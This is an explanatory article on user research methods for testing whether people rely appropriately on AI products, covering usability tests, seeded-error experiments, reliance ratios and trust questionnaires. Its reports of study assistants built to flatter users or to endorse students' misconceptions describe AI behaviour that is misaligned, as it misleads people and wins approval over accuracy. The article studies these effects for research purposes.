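# User research methods for testing trust and safety in AI product interfaces

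## What is tested, and the methods available

User research on trust and safety in AI products examines whether an interface leads users to rely on an AI system when it is right and to catch it when it is wrong. Product teams run these studies before and after a launch, academic groups run them as experiments, and in some industries the law requires them. Most of the methods come from usability research, which developed around software that does the same thing every time someone presses the same button. Systems that generate text produce varying output, and their mistakes tend to look just like their correct answers.

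*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from spring 2023 in which 90 people chose vehicles for an imaginary delivery business. Each person compared five pairs of SUVs and picked the one with more cargo space for its length, using either ordinary web search or a search tool that ran on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. Everyone received the same fifth pair, which included a car whose cargo space the AI tool tended to get wrong by giving the figure for seats up instead of seats folded. On that pair, 47% of the AI group chose correctly, against 93% of the web searchers. Of the 51 people in the AI group, 23 asked one question, got a wrong answer and chose the wrong car. Yet the AI group took about half as long per task, rated the experience 4.41 out of 5 against 3.10, and thought their results just as reliable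 as the web searchers thought theirs.

GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but people still rely on false answers from newer models. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026), 917 people answered questions about short videos, some with help from Gemini 3 Flash, a recent Google model. When the assistant gave false answers, accuracy fell to around 20% among people who had not watched the relevant part of the video, while average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5.

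The SUV tool was a success by the usual measures. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), the international standard on the subject, defines usability as the extent to which particular users reach particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. It lists accuracy under effectiveness, so a team applying it strictly would have caught the problem. But teams often record only whether participants finished, how long they took and how pleased they were. This shortcut does little harm with a booking form, because a failed booking is visible. With an AI answer, an observer who sees a participant finish the task can't tell whether the answer was correct without already knowing the right one.

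Users can be less satisfied with a more accurate assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave participants one of four versions of the same assistant. On a standard test in which a simulated user keeps pushing back, the version instructed to put accuracy above agreement scored 81.9%, the unmodified model 59.6% and a version instructed to flatter 8.7%. Participants found the accurate version less satisfying and less respectful than the other three, including the one instructed to flatter. They were discussing policy opinions and email drafts, which have no answer key, so they weren't knowingly preferring errors. Still, a team that chose its assistant by user ratings would have rejected the most accurate one. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) separates perceived accuracy from satisfaction more directly. Its participants rated invented answers as less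 accurate than genuine ones, but their satisfaction seemed to depend partly on whether they got a definite answer.

### Trust and reliance

Suppose a woman at dinner asks the AI assistant on her phone for the last train home, and it answers 23:40.

Her *trust* is an attitude, the expectation that the assistant will help her get home when she can't be sure and has something to lose. This definition comes from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people deal with autopilots, industrial controls and similar machinery. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Her *reliance* is what she does when she orders dessert and plans for 23:40. Liao's *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI* describes reliance as an observable action, the choice to adopt an AI output. If a system acts on its own, letting the action go ahead also counts as reliance.

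Suppose a diner asks an AI assistant on her phone when the last train leaves, and it answers 23:40. *Appropriate reliance* means adopting the output when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong, so she relies appropriately if she stays for dessert and the train does leave at 23:40. *Overreliance* means accepting a wrong output, as she would if she stayed but the assistant had read the weekday timetable on a Sunday and the last train left at 22:55. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* also counts accepting incomplete output, such as a correct time that leaves out a replacement bus. *Underreliance* means rejecting a correct output, as she would if she doubted the answer and left at ten unnecessarily. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. She shows it if a timetable on the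 restaurant wall lists 22:55 and she still trusts the phone.

*Trust calibration* is the match between how reliable a user thinks the assistant is and how reliable it is. Assessing it takes many journeys. If she believes the assistant gets train times right 19 times in 20 and the true figure is 15, she trusts it too much. Good calibration alone would not protect her, because she could know the true figure and still accept all 20 answers, including the five wrong ones. She also needs some way to tell which answers are wrong. Lee and See use the related term *resolution* for how finely a person's trust follows differences in what the machine can do, such as between an ordinary Tuesday and the day of a strike.

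Researchers need to separate trust, the attitude, from reliance, the behaviour, because each can occur without the other. People sometimes trust a system but have no time to use it, or distrust it but use it because they have no alternative. The same level of trust can also help or hurt. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of information search with chatbots, reports that higher trust went with better accuracy when the chatbot was right and worse accuracy when it was wrong. A rising trust score therefore can't be judged good or bad without checking what people were trusting. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, takes much the same view of trust and confidence ratings.

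*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether practice improves calibration, using reasoning questions and assistants that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the always-wrong assistant 48% of the time, no less than the always-right one (38%). Someone who asks an assistant for a train time finds out the same night if the answer was wrong, but someone who asks about a tax rule may not find out for a year, or ever.

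### What safe use adds

ISO lists avoidance of harm from use as an outcome separate from usability. For AI products, this includes whether users can stop wrong actions and recover from them, as well as notice errors. If the assistant can also buy the ticket, the traveller has to notice that the date is wrong and stop the purchase, perhaps at an *approval prompt*, which asks the user to allow or refuse an action. If she misses the error, she has to be able to cancel and rebook. A person can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. For example, she might notice the wrong date a minute after paying for a non-refundable ticket, too late to get her money back.

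Some harm builds up slowly. Liao lists loss of skill, loss of agency and threats to wellbeing among the possible effects of overreliance. Someone who gets correct travel times from an AI product every evening may, after three years without reading a timetable, struggle to read one when their phone dies. Researchers cannot detect this kind of harm in a one-hour session, whatever they measure.

### The methods

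In *expert review*, a few specialists check the interface against a list of guidelines, without involving users, and record each breach. One such guideline is that a product should make clear what kinds of mistakes it makes and how often. Expert review is cheap, works on a sketch, and finds missing warnings, but it can't show whether anybody reads the existing ones.

In a *cognitive walkthrough*, reviewers step through a single task as a newcomer would. At each step they ask whether the user would know what to do next and understand what just happened. For the train assistant, they would ask whether anything on the screen would prompt the user to check the day. The walkthrough produces a list of predicted failures. Its weakness is that the reviewers, unlike the user, already suspect the answer.

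*Interviews* record what people say about their expectations and past experience, such as when they would rather deal with a person or what makes an answer seem credible. They miss what people fail to notice, which in this field is a lot. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students debug machine-learning code with two chatbots, one of which endorsed their misconceptions. The students did worse with that one, but rated the two equally, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. Interviews and ratings alone would have missed the difference in performance, which the researchers found by giving quizzes before and after the task and recording each code change.

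In a *usability test*, a representative user attempts set tasks while researchers observe and measure. In the *think-aloud* version, the participant also says what they are thinking. The recording captures actions, errors, time and stated reasons, so a think-aloud test is probably the best way to learn why someone did not check an answer. UserTesting's *Methods for testing AI experiences*, a guide from a company that sells such tests, recommends including one task that goes well, one with an ambiguous result and one in which the participant has to correct the AI. The samples are small, and talking through their reasoning may make participants more careful than they would be alone.

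Researchers can also *simulate the system with a hidden person*, a method called "Wizard of Oz". Participants believe they are using a working AI while a researcher types the replies. This lets researchers test a product that does not exist yet and choose exactly which mistakes appear, but the mistakes a person invents may not resemble those of a real AI. The same concern applies to simulated AI in general. Raees and Papangelis found that seven of their 22 studies used simulated AI. Because the method deceives participants, researchers need to explain it to them afterwards.

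In a *diary study*, participants record each use of a product over days or weeks, often with a screenshot. Diaries show how habits form and how the first bad experience affects trust. UserTesting recommends following the same people over time when a team expects behaviour to change once the novelty fades. But participants can only report the errors they notice, so they leave out the others or record them as successes.

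*Surveys* can reach many people and are the standard way to measure trust, but respondents' answers are a weak guide to behaviour, even their own. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI on 33% of a set of tasks, but the actual rate of use was 47%. On the easy tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%.

A *controlled experiment with seeded errors* comes closest to measuring overreliance. Researchers randomly assign people to different versions of an interface, plant known mistakes in the AI's output, and record who accepts them. In Møller and colleagues' study, the assistant answered correctly for two rounds, which gave participants reason to trust it, and then gave plausible but false answers in the third. Participants chose whether to watch the study's videos, so the gap between watchers and non-watchers may partly reflect existing differences between the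 two groups. Experiments can also compare whole interfaces. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) reports that an AI overview lowered the odds of a correct answer relative to a plain page of links, with no difference in confidence. The usual concern is that these experiments are unrealistic. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or paid online workers, often with little at stake in the task.

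An *A/B test* runs the experiment in the live product. The team randomly assigns users to different versions and compares how often they open a source, press thumbs-up or come back the next day. The participants are real users with their own stakes in the outcome, and the samples can be very large. But the team generally doesn't know the right answer to each user's question, so it may choose a version that people like over one that serves them better.

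*Log analysis* uses the same kind of records without random assignment. It shows what people ask, what they edit and which actions they approve, on a much larger scale than laboratory studies can. But the records are hard to interpret. If the traveller asks about her train and then closes the app, she may have been satisfied, misled, or about to check the railway's own site.

### Stages and sample sizes

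Teams use these methods for two purposes. In *formative testing*, they look for problems to fix during design, and the product may change between participants. In *summative testing*, they check whether a finished product meets a standard, so they have to set the standard beforehand and keep the version fixed. A standard that the product must meet before release is a *launch-blocking criterion*. A new model or new hidden instructions can change an AI product's answers while the screen looks identical, so a summative result applies only to the combination of model, instructions and interface that people tested.

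| Method | Main evidence | Do researchers know the right answer? | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Specialists' judgement | Not needed | Formative |
| Cognitive walkthrough | Predicted user steps | Yes, for the chosen task | Formative |
| Interview | Attitudes and memories | Rarely | Formative |
| Think-aloud usability test | Actions and stated reasons | If the task has one | Mostly formative |
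| Hidden-person simulation | Actions | Yes, they write the output | Formative |
| Diary study | Self-reported use over time | Rarely | Formative, or after release |
| Survey | Attitudes | Rarely | Either |
| Seeded-error experiment | Acceptance or rejection of output | Yes | Either |
| A/B test | Live behaviour, compared | Rarely | After release |
| Log analysis | Live behaviour | Rarely | After release |

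How many participants a formative test needs depends on how common the problem is. If a problem affects a share *p* of users, one session misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent sessions all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a problem affects 31% of users (*p* = 0.31), a test with five participants has about an 84% chance of revealing it at least once. The popular advice to test with five people is based on this calculation. Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer calculated the 0.31 as an average from software projects in the early 1990s. For a problem that affects one user in twenty (*p* = 0.05), the chance with five participants is only about 23%, and reaching 84% takes around 36 participants.

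AI errors often fall in that second range, because the AI has to make a mistake and the user has to miss it in the same session. Suppose the train assistant gives a wrong time in one session out of ten, and half of all users would miss it. Then *p* is 0.05, and five sessions will most likely show no failures. If the researchers plant the wrong time in every session, *p* rises to 0.5, and there is a 97% chance that at least one user in five sessions will accept it. This is a strong practical reason to seed errors even in small, informal tests. The calculation assumes that the observer recognises the failure when it happens, which again requires having the right answer to hand.

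Seeing a problem once also doesn't show how common it is. If five participants all catch the planted error, the true miss rate could still be 45%, because at that rate all five would catch it about one time in twenty. Summative tests therefore need larger samples, and US guidance for medical devices recommends at least fifteen people from each distinct user group.

For any study of this kind, it is useful to know what the researchers measured, whom they tested, and what decision the result changed. In the SUV experiment, the researchers measured whether 90 online workers, who did not run delivery businesses, chose correctly between two cars. The result changed the design of a follow-up experiment on colour-coded warnings.

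## Experiments that measure when people follow AI advice

The SUV experiment showed that an AI tool misled people, but it can't identify which people were misled, because nobody in the AI group chose a car before consulting the tool. A few of them would presumably have chosen wrongly without it.

Academic researchers usually measure reliance on AI by asking every question twice. The participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then keeps or changes the first answer. The researchers deliberately make some of the advice wrong. Psychologists developed this two-step experiment to study how people take advice from each other.

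Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ran a typical experiment of this kind with 200 online participants. Each participant read 16 hotel reviews and judged whether each one was genuine or fake. They then saw a text classifier's verdict and gave a final answer. One group saw only the verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most. Participants earned 12 cents for each correct decision and got no feedback during the main task. The classifier was correct on 86% of reviews overall, but the researchers chose 8 reviews it had classified correctly and 8 it had got wrong, so the incorrect advice came from a real system's mistakes.

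The first answer matters because the final answer alone doesn't show whether the advice changed the participant's mind. Suppose the AI labels a fake review "genuine" and the participant's final answer is also "genuine". The advice may have led the participant to abandon a correct answer, or the participant may have already believed the review. Similarly, a participant who "follows" good advice may have already had the correct answer before seeing it.

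If participants see the advice from the start, researchers can still count how many final answers are right and how many match the advice. With a control group that has no AI, they can also measure the advice's average effect, as in the SUV experiment. But they can't tell how many people the advice helped and how many it misled. For example, if it helps ten people and misleads ten others, the average effect is zero.

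Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people in a two-step experiment have already thought about the question and committed to an answer, so they may stick to it. This may explain why their participants took so little advice. Most chatbots show their answer straight away, so two-step experiments probably understate overreliance on them. Researchers could instead predict each person's first answer from data on people who did the same tasks without AI, but that prediction would also be an approximation.

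Researchers also have to choose how often the AI is wrong. An AI that is wrong half the time gives them plenty of errors to study, but participants who notice the errors may become warier than they would be with a product that is nearly always right.

### Counting the outcomes

In a hypothetical experiment, users make 200 yes/no decisions, answering once before and once after seeing an AI's advice. The AI is right in 160 cases, and users' first answers are right in 100 of these and wrong in 60. The AI is wrong in the other 40, and users' first answers are right in 20 of these and wrong in 20. After seeing the advice, users switch to the correct answer in 45 of the 60 cases where only the AI was right. In the 20 cases where only they were right, they switch to the wrong answer in 12 and keep the correct one in 8. They don't change any other answers.

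*Accuracy* is the share of final answers that are right. Here it is (100 + 45 + 8) / 200, or 76.5%. Users alone would have scored 60% and the AI alone 80%.

The *agreement fraction* is the share of final answers that match the advice, here 177 out of 200, or 88.5%. These include 120 cases in which the user and the AI already agreed, so the figure can make reliance look heavier than it was. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the user moved to the AI's answer, here 57 out of 80, or about 71%. Neither measure accounts for whether users were right to agree or to switch.

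Liao defines the *overreliance rate* as the probability that the user agrees with the AI, given that the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI gives 40 wrong answers and users end up agreeing with 32 of them, for a rate of 80%. In 20 of those 32 cases, the user had already made the same mistake unaided. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) counts only cases in which the user initially disagreed with the AI. Users switched to the wrong answer in 12 of those 20 cases, so the rate is 60%. Raees and Papangelis print a formula that divides the same 12 by all 80 initial disagreements, including those in which the AI was right, which gives 15%. Readers therefore need to know the denominator to interpret an overreliance rate, since the same behaviour can produce 80%, 60% or 15%.

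Schemmer and colleagues propose two ratios that use only the initial disagreements, because when user and AI agree from the start nobody can tell whom the user relied on. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of initially wrong answers that users correct when the advice is right:

relative AI reliance = wrong answers corrected after right advice / all initially wrong answers that met right advice = 45/60 = 0.75.

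*Relative self-reliance* is the share of initially right answers that users keep when the advice is wrong:

relative self-reliance = right answers kept despite wrong advice / all initially right answers that met wrong advice = 8/20 = 0.40.

A perfect user would score 1 on both measures, but Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to do this, because people have no way to detect some AI errors.

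Suppose a product team adds a warning that the AI makes mistakes, and users become more cautious. They accept correct advice in 33 of the 60 cases instead of 45, and they keep their right answer in 14 of the 20 cases instead of 8.

| Measure | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.5% | 73.5% |
| Agreement fraction | 88.5% | 79.5% |
| Switch fraction | 71% | 49% |
| Overreliance rate (Liao's definition) | 80% | 65% |
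| Relative AI reliance | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.40 | 0.70 |

With the warning, users kept 6 more right answers but corrected 12 fewer wrong ones, so they made 6 more mistakes overall. A team that set out to reduce overreliance would still call this a success. The AI is right in 60 of the 80 disagreements, so a one-point change in relative AI reliance affects accuracy three times as much as a one-point change in relative self-reliance.

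The warning also made users better at telling good advice from bad. Without it, they switched in 75% of the cases where they should have and 60% of those where they shouldn't have. With it, they switched in 55% and 30%, which widened the gap from 15 to 25 percentage points. Their accuracy still fell, because the warning made them less willing to take advice, good or bad, and the adviser was usually right.

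The warning is worth having if being talked into a wrong answer is more than twice as harmful as sticking with one's own. Whether it is depends on the product and can't be determined from any of these measures.

Schemmer and colleagues add a more demanding test, which is whether the human and the AI together do better than either would alone. To beat the AI, users have to save more right answers from bad advice than they lose by rejecting good advice:

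relative self-reliance × 20 > (1 − relative AI reliance) × 60.

Without the warning, the left side is 8 and the right side is 15. The shortfall of 7 decisions equals the 3.5 points by which users trail the AI. Users would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice, although their overreliance rate would then have been 100%.

### What explanations change

In the hotel experiment, the highlighted words raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance barely changed (71.9% without highlights, 69.5% with them). Schemmer and colleagues take the high self-reliance as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but this seems doubtful. Without highlights, participants gave up 28.1% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time. They took good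 and bad advice at almost the same rate, and mostly kept their first answer.

With the highlights, the two rates were 38.9% and 30.6%, so participants may have shown some real discrimination, but it made little difference. Final accuracy was 56.3% on a task where guessing gives 50%, and neither group did significantly better than its members had done alone.

Other explanations raise one ratio and lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that pointed to influential features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. This is the reverse of the warning example, because users followed both good and bad advice more often. The estimates are very imprecise, ranging from 0.3% to 32.9% for the gain and from 1.0% to 24.6% for the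 loss.

A combined score can hide whether people are telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in ordinary language raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is no real difference. The paper cautions against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. If an AI is right more often than not, almost anything that makes people accept more of its advice will improve the combined score.

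### Three views of the same decisions

Raees and Papangelis selected 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour from 729 search results, and found three views of what the term means. Ten studies take the *traditional view*, comparing the user's final answer with the advice without considering how the user reached it. Another ten take the *appropriateness view*, using the two ratios above, which other researchers adopted quickly after 2023. The remaining two take the *dominance view*, assessing whether the AI's influence on the decision did good or harm. Researchers who take this view tend to work in high-stakes fields such as medicine.

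The table applies all three to the worked example without the warning.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Decisions | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 100 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
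| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 12 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 45 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 15 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

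The labels can be confusing because the dominance view uses "beneficial overreliance" for a user who drops a wrong answer for right advice, which most people would call a success. The appropriateness view seems the most useful for testing an interface because it isolates the decisions that the advice could have changed. But it discards the 20 cases in which the user and the AI were both wrong, and in a real product those errors would go uncaught. Researchers who record the user's first answer can report both figures without collecting more data.

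The review also sorts the things that studies varied by their effect on appropriate reliance.

| Effect | What the studies varied |
|---|---|
| Helped | Steps that make users think before they accept advice; explanations in the form of a deduction; second opinions; cognitive effort |
| Hurt | Harder tasks; a poor first impression of the AI; asking users to assess their own ability; domain knowledge |
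| No effect | Explanations by example; explanations that point to influential features; showing the AI's uncertainty |

This list has limits as a guide for product teams. Harder tasks and domain knowledge are circumstances rather than features anyone would add to an interface, and the entry for domain knowledge rests on a single study of bird identification. "No effect" may also be the result of two effects that cancel out. In the 2024 experiment on explanation styles, examples improved one ratio and worsened the other. In the hotel experiment, highlighting influential words helped, but the review lists that type of explanation as ineffective, based on other studies.

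Another reason for caution is that the studies relied heavily on lay people and crowd workers, which half of the 22 list as a limitation. The average sample of about 309 people is large enough to detect moderate effects, but it is unclear whether people paid to do a task such as classifying birds behave like people with a stake in the answer.

Srinivasan and Thomason used simulated AI for most of their experiments, which raises a similar doubt. For each problem, their program drew a confidence level between 50% and 95% and gave the right advice with that probability. Otherwise, it picked one of the wrong options at random. The researchers therefore knew exactly how well the displayed confidence matched the accuracy of the advice. But a random wrong diagnosis is probably easier to spot than a real model's mistake, which tends to be plausible. They repeated the work with a real language model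 and report that the findings held.

### Trust questionnaires

Many of these studies also ask participants how much they trust the AI. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most common questionnaire in 2000, for automated systems in general. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven of the statements express trust, such as being confident in the system, and five express distrust. In the original data, the trust and distrust ratings had a correlation of about −0.95, so the creators treated them as two ends of one scale. Many researchers have since reversed the scores on the distrust items and averaged all 12.

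In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested whether a questionnaire can measure trust and distrust in AI on a single scale. They showed 1,485 US residents videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car, with one video of each system working well and one of it failing. The failing chatbot made errors such as saying that the sky is brown. Trust averaged 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, so trust scores reflected the gross failure. However, trust and distrust correlated at only −0.70, and a statistical model that separated them fitted the answers better than a model with a single scale.

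Scharowski and colleagues recommend scoring trust and distrust separately, because a middling average could come from a newcomer with no opinion or from an experienced user who trusts a chatbot with poems but distrusts its scientific references. An interface team would want to treat these two people differently. The researchers concede that the split between trust and distrust may partly result from the wording, because people sometimes misread negative statements. Their participants only watched videos, so the study can't connect the scores to reliance.

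Newer instruments are shorter or more specific to AI. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, reports that McGrath and colleagues validated the 12-item scale on current AI applications and produced a three-item version. Scores on the short version predicted how much people intended to rely on a system, which is not the same as how much they actually rely on it.

The 30-item Trust in AI Scale covers ability, integrity and transparency, among other things. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave it to 418 people in the UK who were judging an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Before they started, one group learned that rotating or blurring a photo could change the AI's result a great deal, while other groups saw less. Scores on the scale did not differ reliably between the groups once the analysis accounted for participants' general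 tendency to trust AI. Ratings of individual cases differed more, though inconsistently.

Participants also rated trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy for each case, and the three ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93. People evidently don't separate these ideas the way researchers do. Participants' ratings also didn't come closer to the AI's actual performance over the 15 cases, but they had little to learn from because only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses.

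### When scores and behaviour diverge

In the hotel experiment, the highlighted words changed how often people took correct advice, but average trust was nearly the same with them (4.40 out of 7) as without them (4.45). A team that had asked only about trust would have concluded that the highlights had no effect. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview and think-aloud study, students relied heavily on AI even though they said they had little trust in it, citing invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics.

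Liao presents a simple model that helps to explain this. Let *P*ₘ be the user's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, *P*ₕ the estimate of the chance that they themselves are right, *R* the reward for a right answer and *L* the loss from a wrong one. The expected value of relying on the AI is *P*ₘ*R* − (1 − *P*ₘ)*L*, and that of not relying on it is *P*ₕ*R* − (1 − *P*ₕ)*L*. Subtracting one from the other leaves

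(*P*ₘ − *P*ₕ)(*R* + *L*).

So the user should rely on the AI whenever they think it is more likely to be right than they are. A trust questionnaire asks about something like *P*ₘ, averaged over many questions. It leaves out *P*ₕ, and it leaves out the particular question on the screen. A student who thinks poorly of a chatbot's mathematics and worse of her own will follow the chatbot. (The model ignores the effort of working alone, which surely matters to students as well.)

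Published estimates of the link between trust and behaviour differ widely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between questionnaire scores and following the AI's recommendations, so the scores explained about 18% of the variation. Srinivasan and Thomason report correlations between 0.80 and 0.95, but they pooled decisions by trust rating and correlated the averages, which hides most of the differences between individuals. They also asked for a rating after every problem, just after participants had learned whether the AI was right. Trust may well predict what a large group does next but predict any one person's behaviour poorly. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), which measured several kinds of trust, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, and only modestly.

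There is still a decent case for keeping the questions. Jones and colleagues found that, without feedback, people followed assistants that were always wrong as readily as those that were always right, but their ratings still distinguished somewhat between the two. Participants had noticed signs of poor quality but not acted on them. A team that sees low ratings alongside high acceptance might suspect that users have doubts but no easy way to check them, a problem the team could not detect from behaviour alone.

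Srinivasan and Thomason give a more practical reason to collect trust ratings. In their experiment with 20 doctors, participants accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers used the ratings to decide when to intervene, showing reasons for the advice when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced the sum of overreliance and underreliance in those cases. They also tried to infer trust from the interaction record alone, but couldn't do so accurately enough. The samples are small, and few real products could ask for a rating after every answer. Still, the ratings were useful because the researchers compared them with behaviour on each decision.

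### Decisions without an answer key

Every measure described so far assumes that advice is right or wrong and that people accept or reject it. Liao points out that text from a language model often fits neither assumption. A job applicant may take one paragraph of a suggested cover letter, rewrite another and borrow an idea from a third, so researchers can't count a single act of acceptance. The applicant wants the letter to be persuasive, the employer wants it to be truthful, and rival candidates want it to be fair, so they may not agree on what makes the output good. Raees and Papangelis found that nearly all existing measures come from classification tasks with a fixed answer.

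Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, go further and object to trust calibration as a general goal. They describe a hiker at a fork in a trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct. The hiker follows it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust was well calibrated and her reliance was appropriate, since the advice was correct. But asking which path was shorter was the wrong question, and she might have done better to wait, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker.

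Benk and Sokol base their argument on a distinction from decision theory. In a *small-world* problem, the options and possible outcomes are known, even if their probabilities are not. In a *large-world* problem, people don't know all the options or outcomes and may not have settled what they want. Calibration requires a correct answer to compare trust against and a goal that stays fixed while the person decides. Benk and Sokol accept that it works for small-world problems, but object that researchers have extended it to medicine, law and personal advice without checking whether these conditions hold, often by simplifying a large-world problem until it has a correct answer.

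This criticism seems right about many of the questions people bring to chatbots, though it weakens the experiments less than it may seem to. Whether a hotel review is fake and when a train leaves are questions with correct answers. Even a large-world decision usually contains facts that an AI can get wrong, and the ratios still apply to those. Benk and Sokol don't supply a replacement measure. They sketch three levels at which an AI might help: choosing an option, choosing how to decide, and working out what the goals and alternatives are. They admit that judging a decision by its process is hard when the outcome is a head injury. A usability test could at least probe the problem with a task in which the AI correctly answers a question that doesn't serve the participant's goal, and record whether the participant notices.

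## Confidence labels, source links and added friction in chatbots

In the two-step experiments, researchers knew which advice was wrong. A chatbot's designers usually don't know which answers are wrong when users receive them, so they add features that they hope will lead users to check the answers that need checking. These include confidence labels, deliberate obstacles, and *verification aids*, which are elements such as source links that help users check an output. A good feature lowers acceptance of wrong answers without making people reject many more of the right ones.

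Without such help, whether people check a chatbot's answer seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. Yazan (2026) studied people who had both a chatbot and web search, and found that their decision to check depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots. Some checked regardless of the context, and others trusted the chatbot by default.

### Doubt in words

The simplest addition to a chatbot's answer is a phrase that expresses uncertainty. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which 404 people answered medical questions with an AI's help. These phrases reduced overreliance and raised participants' accuracy. First-person wording such as "I'm not sure, but" worked better than an impersonal remark that there was some uncertainty.

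Small changes in phrasing can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". At 4%, people would also reject nearly every correct answer that began with the first phrase, so the model has to use it mostly when it is wrong.

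### One study in three stages

In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues from the University of Copenhagen and Meta compared confidence and source indicators using interviews, a survey and an experiment. They collected their data in 2025.

In the interviews, eight Americans aged 16 to 29 each spent an hour discussing mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects. All of them wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings. A rating scale would probably have missed this confusion, which matters because a user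 who reads "85%" as "already checked" has less reason to look further.

The survey covered 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was uncertain about health advice, and 59% said the same for everyday questions. The researchers used these answers and the interviews to choose topics for the experiment. Nearly 95% of respondents said they checked some answers but not all, most often by looking online or reviewing the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common methods. These habits are self-reported, and the source-link experiment described below suggests that people check less diligently than they say.

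In the experiment, each of 5,151 US adults studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The topic was a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others an incorrect one, such as a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. The researchers also varied what came with the answer.

| Condition | What participants saw with the answer |
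|---|---|
| No indicator | Nothing |
| Confidence label | "High" or "low" |
| Confidence bubble | The same information in a more prominent chat bubble |
| Confidence percentage | 85% or 30% |
| Source label | Source icons |
| Sources and confidence wording | Source icons and a phrase, such as one stating that plant experts agree |

Participants used five-point scales to rate, among other things, the answer's accuracy, their trust in the chatbot and their overall impression of it. The next screen showed whether the answer was correct, and they rated their trust and impression again.

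Before the reveal, people rated correct answers only slightly more accurate than incorrect ones (3.78 versus 3.63, a gap of 0.16 standard deviations). The type of indicator explained about 0.2% of the variation in these ratings, and no two types differed reliably. Most interviewees had said they preferred the percentage, but it scored lower on trust than the confidence label (by 0.13 standard deviations) and the source label (by 0.16). No indicator differed reliably from having no indicator.

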